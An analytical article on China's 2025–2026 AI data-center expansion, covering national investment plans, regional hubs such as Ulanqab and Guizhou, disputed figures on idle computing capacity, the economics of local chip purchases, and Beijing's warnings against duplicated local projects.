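In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centers. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the NDRC is leading the work, China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and government debt would help pay for it. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. The aim is to link the country's scattered data centers by 2028. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources,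 and the government could still change the plan.

The NDRC gave a larger figure in public on July 31. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This is an estimate of total investment, whereas the 2 trillion yuan is for a specific program run largely by state companies. The larger figure may include the smaller one, so adding them would probably count some money twice.

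MIIT expects China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure, including telecom networks and computing, by 2030. That is less than the NDRC's figure of 4 trillion yuan for computing alone, so the two agencies must define their categories differently. The NDRC may include power supply, for instance. A July 2026 article in Guiyang Daily described energy support as part of the computing network, along with data centers and the connections between them.

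Beijing has not promised local governments any of the three amounts. A city that wants some of the 4 trillion yuan still has to attract a company willing to invest.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

The central government uses a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing to tell cities where data centers should go. In 2022, about 80 percent of China's computing capacity was in the east, while 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west. The NDRC wanted to move computing work that can tolerate a delay closer to that energy, and hoped investment and skilled workers would follow.

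The program has eight hub regions. Three are around large coastal cities: the Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the area of Guangdong near Hong Kong and Macau. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, two large cities in the southwest. The other four are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The program therefore does not move everything to remote provinces.

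Each interior hub is meant to serve particular cities, with Ulanqab serving Beijing and Tianjin, Guizhou serving Guangzhou, and Qingyang in Gansu serving Chengdu and Chongqing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*. Distant hubs are best suited to training models, because a few extra milliseconds of delay between the data center and its users make little difference. Running a finished model to answer users, known as inference, often works better close to them. Wang Chaoyang told Caixin Global that training is moving west and inference east.

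The NDRC has tried to make distance matter less. By the end of 2025, 145 long-distance fiber-optic cables served the hubs, and data could travel between any two of them in under 20 milliseconds, according to *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*. Becoming a hub brings investment and better network access but also stricter targets for energy efficiency and facility use.

Irene and Nick argue that the program has largely failed to move computing west. They cite a 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in which seven of the top ten were on the east coast. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu led, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. They say much of the building has gone to cheaper land near rich eastern cities. The area of Hebei around Beijing is an example.

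In September 2026, BNEF reported that more than half of the country's data center pipeline, meaning projects that developers plan to build or are building, was in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 ranking, which covers data centers that already exist. BNEF says the north and northwest have a much smaller operating fleet.

The two findings are consistent if construction has only recently shifted to the north and northwest. BNEF expects that region to have more capacity than any other by 2028 and about a third of the national total by 2030, which would still leave most capacity elsewhere. Even that forecast depends on developers completing projects that are mostly only planned, and some developers will probably cancel.

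A region's rank also depends on how officials count capacity. In July 2025, China Daily (2025) ranked Inner Mongolia first, with 126,000 P, but it came fifth in the academy's ranking, probably because the two rankings measured different things. Older eastern data centers have many racks of ordinary servers, while Inner Mongolia's newer ones have fewer racks but more AI chips. By August 2026, Inner Mongolia had 363,000 P, so a ranking from 2025 already understates its importance.

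### Ulanqab's boom in numbers

Ulanqab used to call itself China's potato capital. By the end of 2025, it had attracted 84 data center projects with a planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan. By late October 2026, it had signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to Global Times.

As of October, Ulanqab had built 720,000 server racks, of which only 460,000 were in operation. It had a computing capacity of 190,000 P, more than 90 percent of it for AI. Measured against national figures for June, the city had about 3 percent of the country's racks but roughly 8 percent of its AI computing capacity.

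Electricity use is another way to check how much capacity is operating. Data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, an average of about 0.9 GW. That was 85.2 percent more than a year earlier. Plans for three campuses alone total about four times the 0.9 GW average. DeepSeek, the AI developer, plans to add 1 GW, VNET's campus could reach 0.7 GW, and the energy company Envision has designed its Galaxy Campus for more than 2 GW.

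Envision opened the Galaxy Campus in August 2026 and says it could eventually hold up to a million AI chips. But Envision has not disclosed how much power the campus uses now, which chips it will install or who will rent them, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Officials in Hohhot also celebrated 12 agreements worth 186.46 billion yuan in August, but these agreements won't add computing capacity until the data centers are built.

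Even with these caveats, Ulanqab's boom is real. Its capacity rose from 172,000 P in August to 190,000 P in late October. The city had nearly met its 2026–2028 target of just over 200,000 P in the first ten months of the period. Demand may have exceeded officials' expectations, but a target that low was also fairly safe to report to superiors.

Ulanqab is hard to copy. It has strong wind, an average temperature of 4.3°C that makes cooling cheap, and a data connection to Beijing with a delay of about 4 milliseconds. A hotter, more distant county could offer the same tax breaks and still not attract the same companies.

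### Small places in the east

Small eastern localities instead have the advantage of being close to their customers. Jiashan, a Zhejiang county bordering Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) puts the first phase's capacity at 15,000 P and reports that the second phase will double it. Half of the announced capacity was therefore available by July 2026, though that doesn't show how much of it customers use.

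Shatian, a town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan, has a much larger project planned. In July 2026, the authorities announced a 100 billion yuan plan for a computing park on an undeveloped island, to be completed by 2030. At the Jiashan center's cost per P, that money would buy about 600,000 P, more than a quarter of China's intelligent computing capacity in June. The real figure would probably be lower, because the money must also pay for roads and other buildings. None of this capacity exists yet, and a plan this large needs several major companies as customers.

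Shatian is near Guangzhou and Shenzhen, so it could suit companies that need fast responses. But it has to compete with other sites in the region, including Shaoguan, where Chindata is planning its 150 MW first phase. The province may gain little if one site takes tenants from the other.

### What host regions gain in jobs, wages and tax

Ulanqab's computing industry earned 6.835 billion yuan in 2025 and produced 368 million yuan in tax, about 200 yuan per resident. That tax revenue is modest for an industry with hundreds of billions of yuan in signed projects. Some of the projects have not opened yet and may generate more tax later, but deductions for expensive servers will keep tax bills down for a while.

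Data centers also create few permanent jobs. Global Times gives an estimate of about 100 jobs per 100 mu (6.7 hectares). At that rate, VNET's planned 1,100-mu cluster would employ about 1,100 people. If the campus costs $26.5 billion by late 2027, as Epoch AI projects, that comes to roughly $24 million per job.

Construction employs many more people for a time. Nearly 30,000 workers were building computing projects in Ulanqab's high-tech zone in the autumn of 2026, and local families earned money by selling them meals. But companies brought in many of these workers from other parts of China, and those workers will leave when the building stops.

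Some of the industries around data centers may last longer. One local manufacturer ships about 200 server cabinets a day. Other companies hire people to label images and recordings for training AI models, and some of these jobs pay 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a month. Local authorities say related industries employ more than 1,600 people and have created a cumulative total of more than 10,000 job opportunities over the years.

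Guizhou, a poor province in the southwest, has been trying this approach for longer. Huawei, Apple and Tencent have data centers there, and Huawei's largest is in Guian New Area. In research described by LSE, Professor Meng found that the state had heavily subsidized Guizhou's data industry from the start and treated it as a public utility. Local officials knew they couldn't compete for the best AI researchers but thought the province could still have a place in the industry.

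Guizhou's economy has grown by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second slowest in the country, according to figures from the Taiwanese research institute DSET in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*. Building a data center raises GDP even if most of the equipment comes from elsewhere and few residents work there. DSET concludes that the centers have done little for local incomes.

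Their evidence can't show how much of this is due to data centers, which are only one part of Guizhou's economy. Wages might have grown even more slowly without them. Residents of Guian told reporters that the area now has better roads and that villagers can find work close to home. People may be reluctant to criticize government projects, but average wages might not reflect these benefits.

Guizhou's debt makes it harder for the province to wait for larger benefits. DSET ranked its 2024 debt second-highest among China's 31 provinces relative to revenue and fifth-highest relative to GDP. Guizhou borrowed for many kinds of infrastructure, so data centers explain only part of the debt, but every further subsidy competes with interest payments and public services for money. Ulanqab's finances are less exposed as long as companies such as Alibaba pay for their own centers and continue to need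 them.

Data centers can also harm the environment. Ulanqab often has droughts, and residents could object if data centers competed with farms for water. In 2025, though, the city's data companies used 1.54 million cubic meters of water, only 0.33 percent of the city's total, and regional rules ban them from cooling their equipment with groundwater. Their water use could still rise as new centers open, even if each one becomes more efficient.

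Local officials know that hosting servers brings limited rewards. Liu Huansuo, a deputy director of Ulanqab's big data administration, warned that the region could become little more than a landlord for server rooms. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including vouchers, and has created a 3 billion yuan technology fund, according to an article by Lian Peng. The city has also opened a platform for trading AI services, hoping to earn more from AI than from land and electricity. That will be difficult while the companies that own the chips and models keep most of their researchers in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

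## How much computing capacity stands idle

Host regions earn little from idle servers, but published figures differ on how much capacity is idle. In mid-2026, the central government reported that Chinese data centers were 71.4 percent full. Chinese commentators claim that customers use much less of the country's AI computing capacity, either 36.8 percent or about 30 percent. These percentages mostly measure different things, and only the official one has a clear source.

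### How a center can be 71 percent full and mostly idle

Rack occupancy is the share of a data center's racks that hold installed equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. Operators keep some installed chips back for repairs, testing or their own work, and customers rent only part of the chip time that operators offer. Chips rarely run at full speed even during rented hours. A chip's load is the work it does in those hours as a share of the most it could do.

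A center's load depends partly on its operator's skill. Chips that train a model together have to wait for one another's results, and one fault can stop the whole job. Wang Yue of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said centers with the same amount of hardware differ markedly in useful output. United Daily News's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* reports that she attributes this to how well operators divide up tasks, avoid network congestion and recover from faults.

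Suppose a center has room for 10,000 chips, spread evenly across its racks. The percentages below are invented.

| Measure | Rate | Chips' worth of capacity left | Share of installed chips | Share of full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71% | 7,100 | 100% | 71% |
| Time offered for rent | 80% | 5,680 | 80% | 57% |
| Time sold | 50% | 2,840 | 40% | 28% |
| Load while in use | 60% | 1,704 | 24% | 17% |

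The mayor can truthfully say the center is 71 percent full. A lender would find that customers pay for 28 percent of its full capacity, and an engineer would find that the installed chips do 24 percent of the work they could. Each rate in the table is at least 50 percent, but when they are multiplied together, the center does only 17 percent of the work it could.

The same calculation can be done in chip-hours (one chip available for one hour). The 7,100 installed chips supply about 62 million chip-hours over a year of 8,760 hours, and customers buy about 25 million of them.

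Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences writes in a 2026 Yicai commentary, *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, that clusters of at least 10,000 chips generally have over 70 percent of their racks filled, but their server utilization is 25 to 40 percent. Irene and Nick cite a worse case from a state newspaper, a center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Less than half its racks were filled, and less than 30 percent of the installed servers' capacity was in use, so the center was using under 15 percent of what it could hold. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

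### Where the published figures come from

Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's information and communications bureau, announced the 71.4 percent figure at a press conference on July 20, 2026, according to IT Home's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). It is for the end of June. Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, repeated the figure four months later in a commentary warning against a rush to build, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*.

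Xie counted data centers of every kind. General-purpose servers take up many of the racks but, by Guo's figures, provide only 4.4 percent of China's computing capacity. National rack occupancy is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips have customers. It also hides regional differences, since a 2026 CAICT survey found that only seven provinces had occupancy above 75 percent.

The figure of 36.8 percent is harder to trace. Saige Dadao credits it to CAICT and reports that China used 1.4 billion of the about 3.8 billion chip-hours of AI computing available in 2025. Guo gives the same percentage without a year and credits his data to several institutions. Neither names the original publication, and the figure doesn't appear in CAICT's April 2026 report on AI computing services.

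The 3.8 billion chip-hours also look too few to cover the whole country. They equal about 434,000 chips running all year. Even if each chip could do 1 P, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100, they would total 434,000 P. MIIT's growth figures imply that China had about 789,000 P in mid-2025, and many of its chips were slower than an H100. The count may include only computing offered to outside customers and leave out chips that technology companies keep for their own use. In that case, Guo's claim that more than 60 percent of the country's AI computing stands idle is too broad.

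Saige Dadao attributes the lowest figure, about 30 percent, to an AI research institute owned by the server maker Inspur. Guo describes it as the average utilization of AI chips in 2025, citing CAICT, Inspur and MIIT data. Neither explains how it was measured. The two lower figures could both be right if 36.8 percent is the share of time in use and 30 percent also accounts for load, but neither writer makes that distinction.

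Both figures are therefore unconfirmed, though there is better evidence that local governments have a problem. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), CAICT acknowledged that some AI computing facilities are used much more than others, and said that those built by local governments or state-owned platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. It gave no national percentage there.

Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a North American data center vacancy rate of about 1 percent. The comparison makes China look worse than it should, because vacancy measures whether space is rented, and a fully rented American data center can still contain idle chips.

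A city also should not aim for 100 percent utilization, because a center that handles users' questions needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day. If demand in that hour is twice the daily average, the center can use at most half its capacity on average without turning customers away.

### Why local centers struggle to find customers

Guo traces most idle capacity to two groups: traditional and smaller commercial data centers, and computing platforms owned by local governments. The national telecom companies, by contrast, make money overall. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because among centers with around 1,000 chips, the best reach 60 to 85 percent utilization, while most of those that are state-owned or in western China manage 25 to 45 percent and lose money year after year.

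Some local centers bought chips that few customers want. The Study Times commentary, as summarized by ET Net, criticizes companies owned by local governments for buying mid- and low-end chips that can't keep up with larger AI models. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training, have to fit into the chips' memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. Ten chips with 100 gigabytes each could hold them, but it would take 40 chips with 25 gigabytes each, which would spend more time exchanging data.

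Weaker chips still have uses. CAICT considers a center with around 100 P enough to run finished models and train small ones, while training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. A city with a small center could therefore look for hospitals or factories that need modest models, but it would struggle to attract a leading AI developer.

Software makes customers more cautious about unfamiliar chips. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and CAICT notes that moving a model from one maker's chips to another's can require extensive rewriting. Suppose a startup pays 1 million yuan a year to rent Nvidia chips, and a local center offers chips from a little-known brand for 600,000. If adapting the software costs 500,000 yuan in engineers' time, switching would leave the startup 100,000 yuan worse off in the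 first year. A compute voucher would reduce the rent but not the engineering work. According to Guo, centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at nearly full capacity, while most centers with lesser-known brands stand idle.

Older data centers often can't take AI servers. A server with eight Nvidia A100 chips can draw 6.5 kilowatts, while the standard rack used in Chinese statistics has a capacity of 2.5 kilowatts. A building designed for ordinary servers may lack the wiring and cooling for denser ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, found that such buildings are expensive to convert, which helps explain why racks can sit empty during a shortage of AI computing. Some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing, according to a ministry newspaper that Irene and Nick cite.

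Distance matters too, though probably less than critics of local officials suggest. The west has 32.6 percent of China's AI computing capacity but only 11 percent of demand, according to market estimates that Guo cites. The east has 55.9 percent of capacity and 74 percent of demand. Guo says data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for uses such as coordinating self-driving cars. But a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer can tolerate a much longer delay, and connections between the national hubs are much faster. Distance therefore does little to explain why a center on one of those routes is idle if its chips are suitable.

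Many of these problems began when cities bought equipment before they had customers. The Study Times article describes local governments securing land and resources early to gain a place in the industry, without properly considering who would use the centers. Guo compares this to property development, where cities put up a building and then wait for tenants. Customers increasingly expect technical help and finished results as well as servers, so a financing vehicle whose experience is in building offices may have little to sell them.

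Guo adds that demand can change before a center opens. Many centers planned for storing data or training models opened as companies began to need more inference. Training accounted for more than 70 percent of computing demand when CAICT wrote its report, but CAICT expects inference to account for more than 70 percent in future. Inference needs computing that is spread over many places and available at short notice. A center built to rent all its chips to one developer for months would need different software, networks and sales staff to serve inference customers.

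### Why leading companies still lack computing power

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that almost no chip in the company's cloud servers is idle, according to Saige Dadao. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned, and its president, Martin Lau, blamed a shortage of AI chips. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that limited computing supply was still holding back AI use.

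Tencent can't solve this by renting every spare chip in the country, because scattered chips are poorly suited to training a large model. If the chips came from different makers, Tencent would also have to adapt its software several times. It makes more sense to compete for good chips at home or rent computing abroad.

Spare capacity may also be available at the wrong time. Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication told a conference in November 2026 that chips are scarce at busy hours and idle at others, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. He said no time-of-day pricing encourages customers to move their work to quieter hours. He argued that the industry should judge centers by how much productive work they complete, since a customer can rent a chip without using it well.

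Beijing hopes to match supply with demand by connecting data centers. At the end of 2025, its national computing platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could direct work to only 110,000 P of computing capacity, about 7 percent of the country's AI capacity, based on figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, claimed in Guiyang Daily that coordination between centers had raised utilization across one network from below 50 percent to full capacity. However, his company is involved in the network, and the article doesn't define full capacity.

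Connections will probably help most with small, flexible jobs, such as running many copies of a modest model overnight, but they can't give an old chip more memory. Guo also warns that combining different types of chips sharply reduces their efficiency.

Guo's estimate of a national shortage of about 17 percent appears to rest on a forecast of capacity, not demand. Guo compares 2.185 million P of AI capacity in June with expected demand of 2.5765 million P in 2026, but China Science Daily (2026) reports the second figure as a forecast of China's capacity, made by Inspur and the market research company IDC. Comparing capacity in June with expected capacity for the year can't show a shortage. By the end of September, capacity had already reached 2.592 million P, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhuanet's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Tencent's failure to buy enough chips is much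 better evidence of a shortage.

### Whether building early pays off

Supporters of early construction argue that the idle centers will fill as AI use grows. Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads, said that companies were building infrastructure for the next 10 or 20 years, and compared this to building railways and highways (Yang Jie, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). Moore Threads benefits when local governments buy more chips, but the argument is worth answering because demand has grown very fast.

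China's AI models processed about 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official data cited by CAICT. Daily use thus grew about 40 percent in three months, while national AI computing capacity grew about 18 percent. By July, a government spokesperson put daily use at several hundred trillion, as reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Token counts measure computing demand imperfectly, because some models need more computing per token than others, but growth on this scale could take up the capacity of many chips.

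Growth in token use may not put local governments' idle chips to work. CAICT cites a People's Daily report that ByteDance's Doubao models handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March. If that figure is comparable with the national total, ByteDance accounted for most of the country's token use. The company can build or rent large data centers, so its growth helps a place like Ulanqab far more than a county with a few hundred unfamiliar chips.

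Railways also last much longer than chips. Suppose a local center spends 1 billion yuan on chips that last five years. Selling all its time would bring in 350 million yuan a year, and running it costs 50 million. It sells only 30 percent of its time in the first two years, for total sales of 210 million. The result then depends on the next three years:

| Years 3–5 | Total sales over five years | Profit or loss before interest |
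|---|---|---|
| Still sells 30 percent | 525 million yuan | Loses 725 million |
| Sells 90 percent after rental prices fall by 40 percent | 777 million yuan | Loses 473 million |
| Sells 90 percent at the original price | 1.155 billion yuan | Loses 95 million |
| Sells 90 percent after rental prices rise by 40 percent | 1.533 billion yuan | Earns 283 million |

Filling the center in year three doesn't make up for two poor years unless rental prices also rise. If the city had waited two years, bought the same chips for the same money and rented out 90 percent of their computing time for five years at the original rental price, it would have earned 325 million yuan.

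The hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100, an older chip, on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Guo reports that some high-end chips in China can sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years. Buying those chips early could have been a good investment, and a city that waited might have paid more or found none for sale.

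But these are the chips customers already compete to rent. Their prices show that buying good chips early can be profitable, but give little reason to keep weak ones until the market improves. Guo estimates that even investors in clusters of 10,000 chips need six to eight years to recover their money, longer than the five-year life in the example.

Building early makes more sense for land, power lines and buildings, which last much longer than chips and take time to prepare. A city that waits for customers before preparing a site may lose them to a place that has one ready. It can instead prepare the site and buy the chips only after a customer has signed a contract and specified what it needs. That would lower its rack occupancy for a while, but an empty rack costs far less than one full of chips that nobody rents.

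## What central leaders have warned against since 2025

In July 2025, Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed its own AI industry. Central officials and Party newspapers have since complained about copycat projects. They object mostly to duplication, debt and waste, and they usually call for faster progress in AI at the same time.

### How much force a warning carries

The form of a warning matters to local officials as much as its wording. A speech by Xi carries the most political weight, because Party committees have to study it and inspectors can later cite it against officials who ignored it. But he tends to speak in general terms and rarely sets a limit that a city could break. The Party also decides when the public can read the full text. People's Daily (2026) reported on its January 21 front page that Xi had addressed provincial and ministerial leaders the day before,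 but the Party journal Qiushi did not publish the full speech until April 30.

When People's Daily quotes Xi on its front page, officials across the country know that the leadership wants them to notice the remark. A ministry briefing may contain more detail but has less authority, since a ministry cannot give orders to a province. A commentary in a Party newspaper commits nobody to anything. Its writer can be blunter than a minister, and readers often can't tell whether a senior leader wanted the article.

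Binding rules, such as the January 2026 rules on government investment funds, set out who must do what, and officials can face consequences for breaking them. The warnings described below do not have that force on their own.

### Xi's question and the NDRC's promise

At a conference on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that new projects always involved the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) took the quotation from the front page of People's Daily and linked it to concerns about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad.

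Xi clearly expected the answer to be no, but he didn't say which provinces should stop, so a governor could agree with him and assume he meant other provinces. In his conference speech, which Qiushi (2026) published six months later, Xi gave cities the more general instruction to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition." He also called innovation the main driving force for cities and asked for more breakthroughs in new quality productive forces.

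The NDRC addressed the issue on August 29, 2025, three days after the State Council released its AI Plus plan. Zhang Kailin, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-tech department, said, "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach," Fortune reported. Zhang wanted provinces to coordinate and develop AI according to their resources and existing industries, but did not say which part of the sector had too much investment.

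At the same briefing, Zhang promised more government investment in major AI projects (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*). The NDRC also pledged stronger support for expanding computing capacity (Nurmamat, *China doubles down on AI*). A mayor could therefore cite the briefing to justify either building a data center or waiting.

That November, the NDRC made a similar complaint about humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said more than 150 companies were making very similar machines, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025). She worried that these machines would squeeze out real research and development. The NDRC objected to the duplication partly because it could hold the technology back.

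### Xi's instructions to provincial leaders

Xi returned to the subject on January 20, 2026, in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. According to the full text in Qiushi, he told them not to rush in all at once (*yihong er shang*) or recklessly follow trends when developing new quality productive forces. He also warned them against abandoning the strengths of traditional industries.

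Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) describes this as a warning against an AI spending race. This interpretation is reasonable because AI is central to what Xi means by new quality productive forces, but he did not mention AI in that passage. The article also reports that he called AI "epoch-making" at the session, but the phrase does not appear in the Qiushi text.

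His comments on infrastructure apply more directly to data centers. He said officials should compare costs with returns and match projects to needs, without neglecting shortages or building so far ahead that they waste money. He also criticized some local governments and departments for following trends in their five-year plans, raising targets at each level, and having outside contractors write the plans.

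Xi linked these problems to how the Party assesses officials. He wanted to prevent a vicious circle in which "numbers produce officials and officials produce numbers," meaning officials win promotion with good figures and so have reason to invent them.

But Xi also told local governments that their plans must be consistent with higher-level plans, including the national one, while suiting local conditions. Since the national plan for 2026–2030 promotes AI and computing, a province that left them out could appear to be ignoring Beijing. All 31 provinces included both in their plans, in effect answering yes, at least on paper, to the question Xi asked in July 2025.

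In March, Xi urged Jiangsu's delegation to the national legislature to compete for the lead in science and technology and to plan ahead for future industries, according to Huanqiu. This fits his January warning if planning ahead means funding research before anyone needs the products. But an official could also use Xi's remarks to justify building a data center before it has customers.

### Copycat subsidies

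On September 12, 2026, the state-run Economic Daily criticized local governments for offering similar subsidies and competing by copying one another's projects, according to Lianhe Zaobao. In some places, badly designed subsidies paid out little of the promised money and left funds idle. Other places invested heavily in projects but neglected the customers and local uses needed to sustain them.

The newspaper blamed officials who treat the speed of a project as a measure of their own performance. It also said some don't understand what AI companies need at different stages. A young company may need help paying for computing time, while an older one may need customers. The newspaper still wanted local governments to support AI, but it proposed matching subsidies to these needs and ending subsidy contests between regions.

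### What Xi said in Ulanqab

On October 16, Xi visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has attracted many data centers. The Korea Times reports that he cautioned there against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. But the phrase "blind competition" appears in neither Xinhua's Chinese account nor its English version, *Xi Focus* (2026).

In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi said that the computing industry's growth was accelerating and its prospects were broad. He wanted completed projects to run efficiently and later ones to finish on schedule. He also told regions to adopt the correct view of performance, use their comparative advantages and suit their plans to local conditions. In the same sentence, he told them to keep up with the times and seize opportunities.

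An official in a county with little electricity and few technology companies could interpret this as advice to stay out of computing, but in Ulanqab, which has plenty of both, it amounted to encouragement. Xi brought Vice Premier He Lifeng with him, and United Daily News reports that NDRC head Zheng Shanjie also came. All three are unlikely to have visited to tell the city to stop building.

In a commentary published by Xiamen's official news site, state broadcaster CCTV said that Politburo and State Council meetings in 2026 had called for stronger planning and construction of six national networks: computing, water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Some of the construction that local officials now oversee therefore carries out orders from Beijing.

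### The Study Times commentary

The bluntest criticism of local computing projects came in a commentary in the Party newspaper Study Times on November 25, 2026: "Building computing centers is not difficult; the difficulty lies in putting them to use." The commentary contrasted companies owned by local governments, which are limited to weaker chips, with large internet companies that buy advanced ones, run them at full capacity and earn enough from AI to keep investing.

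According to the excerpt published by ET Net, a local government's center that can't find paying customers after it opens may never recover the cost of construction, maintenance, electricity and chips that lose value every year. The losses then strain the finances of local state-owned companies and could create wider financial risks.

The commentary used the same phrase for rushing in that Xi had used in January. It argued that markets should play the decisive role in allocating resources, but it also said the computing industry would keep growing. It criticized officials for grabbing land and blindly buying chips in the "early period" of construction, so some of those centers may date from before Xi's July 2025 question. The article is therefore weak evidence that officials defied him.

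### No call for slower AI

In these warnings, neither Xi, the NDRC nor the two newspapers called for slower AI development on safety grounds. In January, Xi said that AI had brought "latent hazards" along with its benefits, and that China had to get better at using its opportunities and at avoiding risks through governance. He did not suggest delaying more capable models or limiting the computing power used to train them.

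On the day Xi visited Ulanqab, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on AI Plus. According to United Daily News, the meeting called for technical breakthroughs, better algorithms and wider use of AI in the economy. It also called for stronger risk assessment and for holding the "safety bottom line." The phrase implies that some risks are unacceptable, but the meeting did not specify which ones or what Beijing would do if a model came close to causing them.

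Xi also asked for safe computing projects in Ulanqab. The word he used, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so he may have been thinking of cyberattacks or power failures rather than dangerous AI models.

The warnings about local projects are economic complaints. Beijing could still be privately worried about advanced AI, or could use separate safety regulations to limit it.

### The investigation of Chen Jining

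On the evening of November 24, 2026, the day before the Study Times commentary appeared, the authorities announced that the Party's discipline commission and the state anti-corruption agency were investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. The one-sentence notice, carried by China National Radio, included no company names or details of the suspected conduct. Nobody had established a link to AI investment by late November.

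Chen is an environmental scientist who was president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing before moving to Shanghai in 2022. He had a reputation for supporting technology companies, and some observers expected him to join the Politburo's standing committee, the Party's top leadership body. He is the fourth member of the current Politburo to come under investigation, according to United Daily News's *上海市委書記陳吉寧落馬！ 成第4名被查的20屆政治局委員*. The other three are He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, who were senior military leaders, and Ma Xingrui, a former Party secretary of Xinjiang.

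Shanghai's Party leadership met that night and declared its support for the decision, but United Daily News reports that the authorities still gave no details. Chen Liangyu, the previous Shanghai secretary to fall while in office, fell in 2006 over misuse of the city's social security fund. His case shows that a Shanghai leader's fall can involve public money without involving the city's leading industries.

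Shares in three Shanghai chip companies fell the next day, before investors knew what Chen was accused of. The AI chip designer Biren, in which the city's funds had invested, fell 24.7 percent in Hong Kong. Iluvatar CoreX, another AI chip designer, fell 18.5 percent, and the chip manufacturer Hua Hong fell 17.3 percent, according to The Korea Times. Shareholders may have feared that companies close to the city would lose support or attract investigators.

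The American asset manager KraneShares said the Party's investigation of Chen had contributed to the losses, along with weakness among AI suppliers elsewhere in Asia. It did not expect Beijing to withdraw its support for technology. The fall in share prices shows that investors were nervous, but it is not evidence of the Party's reasons for investigating Chen.

The timing of the Study Times commentary doesn't show a connection either. Its editors could have planned an article about underused computing centers well before the announcement, since the problem was already familiar. Local officials who suspect a connection may still become more cautious about AI deals, even if there is none. That caution could fade quickly if the Party later publishes charges unrelated to AI.

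### Whether local governments built less

China added more computing capacity after Xi's question of July 2025, whereas a sharp drop in construction should eventually have led it to add less. The table shows the official totals for 2026 and estimates for 2025 calculated from their annual growth rates.

| End of month | Intelligent computing capacity | Average added per quarter since the previous date |
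|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 753,000 P | — |
| June 2025 | About 789,000 P | About 36,000 P |
| September 2025 | About 1.054 million P | About 265,000 P |
| March 2026 | 1.882 million P | About 414,000 P |
| June 2026 | 2.185 million P | 303,000 P |
| September 2026 | 2.592 million P | 407,000 P |

The first increase is especially uncertain because the NDRC rounded the growth rate behind the March 2025 estimate. It also covers only one quarter before the warning, too short a period to show what was normal. Part of the jump in summer 2025 could come from officials finding chips they had previously missed. The later figures are more reliable and show no lasting slowdown.

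In late 2025, several months after Xi's question, Ulanqab adopted a three-year plan to become a "token city". It had 89 data center projects by the end of June 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao, and had signed 109 by August, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). The two counts may be based on different definitions, so the city did not necessarily sign 20 projects in two months.

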